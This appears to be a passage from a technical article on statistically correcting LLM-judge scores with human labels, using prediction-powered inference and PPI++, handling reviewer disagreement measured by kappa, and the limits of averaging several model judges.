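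Even a few hundred labels may not be enough. Suppose the operator labels 100 good and 100 bad pieces in each phase of the example and has unlimited scores from the judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points in the early phase and 27 in the late one. If the operator instead ignored the judge and had people label 200 random pieces per phase, the margin would be about 7 points.

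If half of the pieces are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to beat using the same labels for human evaluation alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier benchmark.

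### Prediction-powered estimation

Pipelines usually record scores on a scale, and for these there is a simpler method called prediction-powered inference. The operator has people score a random sample of pieces from each phase and calculates

estimate = average judge score on all pieces + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

Suppose the judge's average score rises from 66 to 78. On average, people rate the early sample 2 points lower than the judge does, and the late sample 13 points lower. The estimated human averages are then 64 and 65, a gain of 1 point compared with the judge's 12.

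The uncertainty comes mainly from the human sample. If the difference between human and judge scores has an SD of 10 points, 100 labels per phase give an interval of about −1.8 to 3.8 points for the gain. This interval is too wide to show whether the pieces improved slightly, but it rules out a gain of 12 points. Even 20 labels per phase would be enough to rule that out. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points would take about 400 labels per phase.

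Like anchors, the sample must resemble the pieces it is used to correct, so it should be drawn at random from the same phase. Reviewers also shouldn't see the judge's score. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict.

A judge can be inaccurate even when the average difference is small. In the same study, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled to leave a net error of only 4 percentage points. Such a judge may be acceptable for estimating an average, but not for a gate that accepts or rejects individual items.

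A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = average human score on the sample + λ × (average judge score on all pieces − average judge score on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the simple method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. If judge scores are plentiful and the operator chooses the best λ, the fraction of human labels saved equals the square of the correlation between judge and human scores. The correlation for Claude Sonnet on Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays was a little over 0.5, which would save only about a quarter of the labels. A correlation of 0.8 would save nearly two thirds.

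PPI++ doesn't give reliable estimates when the judge is very poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the lead at about 14 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Most of its confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

### When reviewers disagree

All of these corrections treat human scores as the standard, but people often disagree about writing. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or have a procedure for settling disputes. That assumption was far from true in Zhao and colleagues' study of social media posts.

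DeepSeek-V3 wrote posts for 96 invented tasks, first from a plain request and then with context added step by step. A Qwen model scored each post three times, with no information about how much context DeepSeek-V3 had received. Two people independently reviewed the posts for 24 of the tasks, and a third settled large disagreements. The table shows how much each addition changed the scores on a five-point scale.

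| Context added | Outcome | Change in judge's score, all tasks | Change in human score, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed description of the task | Fit with the task | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Profile of the brand | Fit with the brand | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Style notes from successful posts | Fit with the brand | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| Original context during revision | Preservation of the task | +0.29 | +0.19 |

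The people and the judge agreed on the direction of only one change in four. Yet the judge's repeated scores were fairly consistent, with a weighted kappa of 0.71 to 0.82, so an operator who rescored the posts and got similar results might have trusted the judge too much.

The human results don't prove the judge wrong either. All four intervals for the human changes include zero, and the people reviewed far fewer tasks. None of the judge's results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers work for the company that develops the system, but they set their analysis plan in advance and reported the unfavourable results.

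The agreement between the first two reviewers was striking, with a kappa of 0 for fit with both the task and the brand. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Very different pairs of reviewers can have a kappa near 0. If two reviewers each pass 95 of 100 posts, and 90 of those are the same posts, they agree on 90% of posts. Chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so their kappa is slightly below zero. Two reviewers who toss coins would also have a kappa of about zero, with 50% agreement. The first pair could still give a useful estimate of how many posts are acceptable.

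Scores clustered near the top of the scale can cause this problem, and the judge's average scores in the study were above 4. But the reviewers differed by two points or more 129 times across the rating criteria, so clustering isn't the whole explanation. Weighted kappa is also 0 if one reviewer gives every post the same score, whatever scores the other gives. A table of both reviewers' scores would show whether they had different tastes or one of them used little of the scale.

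Kappa can't be calculated if both reviewers give every piece the same score. This happened on one criterion when Lehmann and Vahdati had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the 54 harness revisions twice. Both passes gave every revision the top rating, so their perfect agreement didn't show whether the model could tell good revisions from bad. On another criterion kappa was 0.96, but both passes came from the same model, so they could have shared the same mistakes.

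Human scores can still be used to compare phases when reviewers disagree. Random disagreement increases the SD, so the operator needs more labels. Differences in strictness are more dangerous because they can look like a gain if a lenient reviewer scores the late pieces and a strict one scores the early pieces. When both reviewers score pieces from both phases, in random order and without dates, each reviewer's strictness cancels out in the comparison.

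Asking a narrower question also helps, because reviewers may disagree about whether an article has depth but agree about whether a source supports a claim. Having them choose the better of two unlabelled articles, as in Stroganov's blind comparison of prompts, avoids differences in how they use a scale. If they still disagree consistently because one values brevity and the other detail, the operator should report their results separately. A third reviewer can settle individual disputes, but Zhao and colleagues note that this doesn't make the original scores more reliable.

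### Whether several models can replace people

An operator without human reviewers could use several held-out judges from different developers. This would reduce errors peculiar to one model, including any preference for text from its own family. Judges don't always show this preference. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's net error was almost the same for items from its own developer's model as for items from the other three models.

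Averaging can't remove errors that the judges share. Suppose each judge's estimate of the gain between phases has an error with an SD of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of *k* judges then has an error with an SD of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If σ is 5 points and the judges' errors are independent, averaging five judges' scores reduces the error to 2.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 4.6, and adding more judges can't bring it below 4.5. Scoring more pieces doesn't help either if all the judges overrate the longer articles that the pipeline now writes.

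On Fiedler's biology questions, two judges made the same error. Mistral Large put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind Qwen 2.5, and the second judge, Gemma 4, put it 11.5 points behind, although Gemma 3 was actually ahead. The judges came from different developers, and Gemma 4 is a newer relative of Gemma 3. An operator who saw them agree would have become more confident in the wrong answer. On maths questions, where the two models were practically equal, both judges again put Gemma 3 behind, by about 4 points. Two judges and two subjects are too few to show how common such errors are, but Alexander's graders, which came from several developers, also barely lowered a project's score when its headline result was false.

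Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If scores rise by 12 points with the in-loop scorer but by only 1 with several held-out judges, most of the rise is probably specific to the in-loop scorer. If scores rise by 12 with all of them, the pieces may be better, or they may have picked up features that language models in general overrate.

A small sample of human scores can help distinguish these cases. The panel's average serves as the judge score in the prediction-powered formula, and if it has a correlation of 0.7 with human scores, the operator needs only about half as many human labels as without the panel. People still have to label some output from both the early and late phases, because the panel's errors can change as the writing does.
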